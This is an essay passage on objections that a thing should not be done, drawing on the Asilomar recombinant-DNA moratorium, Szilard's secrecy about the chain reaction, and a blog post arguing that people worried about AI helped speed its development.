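The saying is no answer to someone who objects that a thing *should not* be done. Some of these objections are to the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. A surgeon who tries an untested operation without the patient's consent has done wrong even if the patient recovers. Many others, like the Hague delegates' objection to bombing from balloons, assume that the attempt will succeed.

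Sometimes the objectors are also the people doing the work, so it makes no sense to tell them not to interrupt it. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species postponed certain experiments and asked their colleagues everywhere to do the same, because they feared they might create a dangerous microbe. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, most of the experiments went ahead under safety rules.

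Unlike other doubters, an objector who expects a technology to work has to be careful about explaining why, because the explanation may help somebody build it. Szilard at first kept the chain reaction secret for this reason. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argues that people worried about AI did the opposite. Some of them helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants, and others showed that larger models would improve predictably, which made it much less risky to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in them. The post suggests that it might have been better to copy Szilard's initial secrecy, but grants that others might have made the same discoveries anyway. In that case, silence would have delayed AI very little and given the public less warning.
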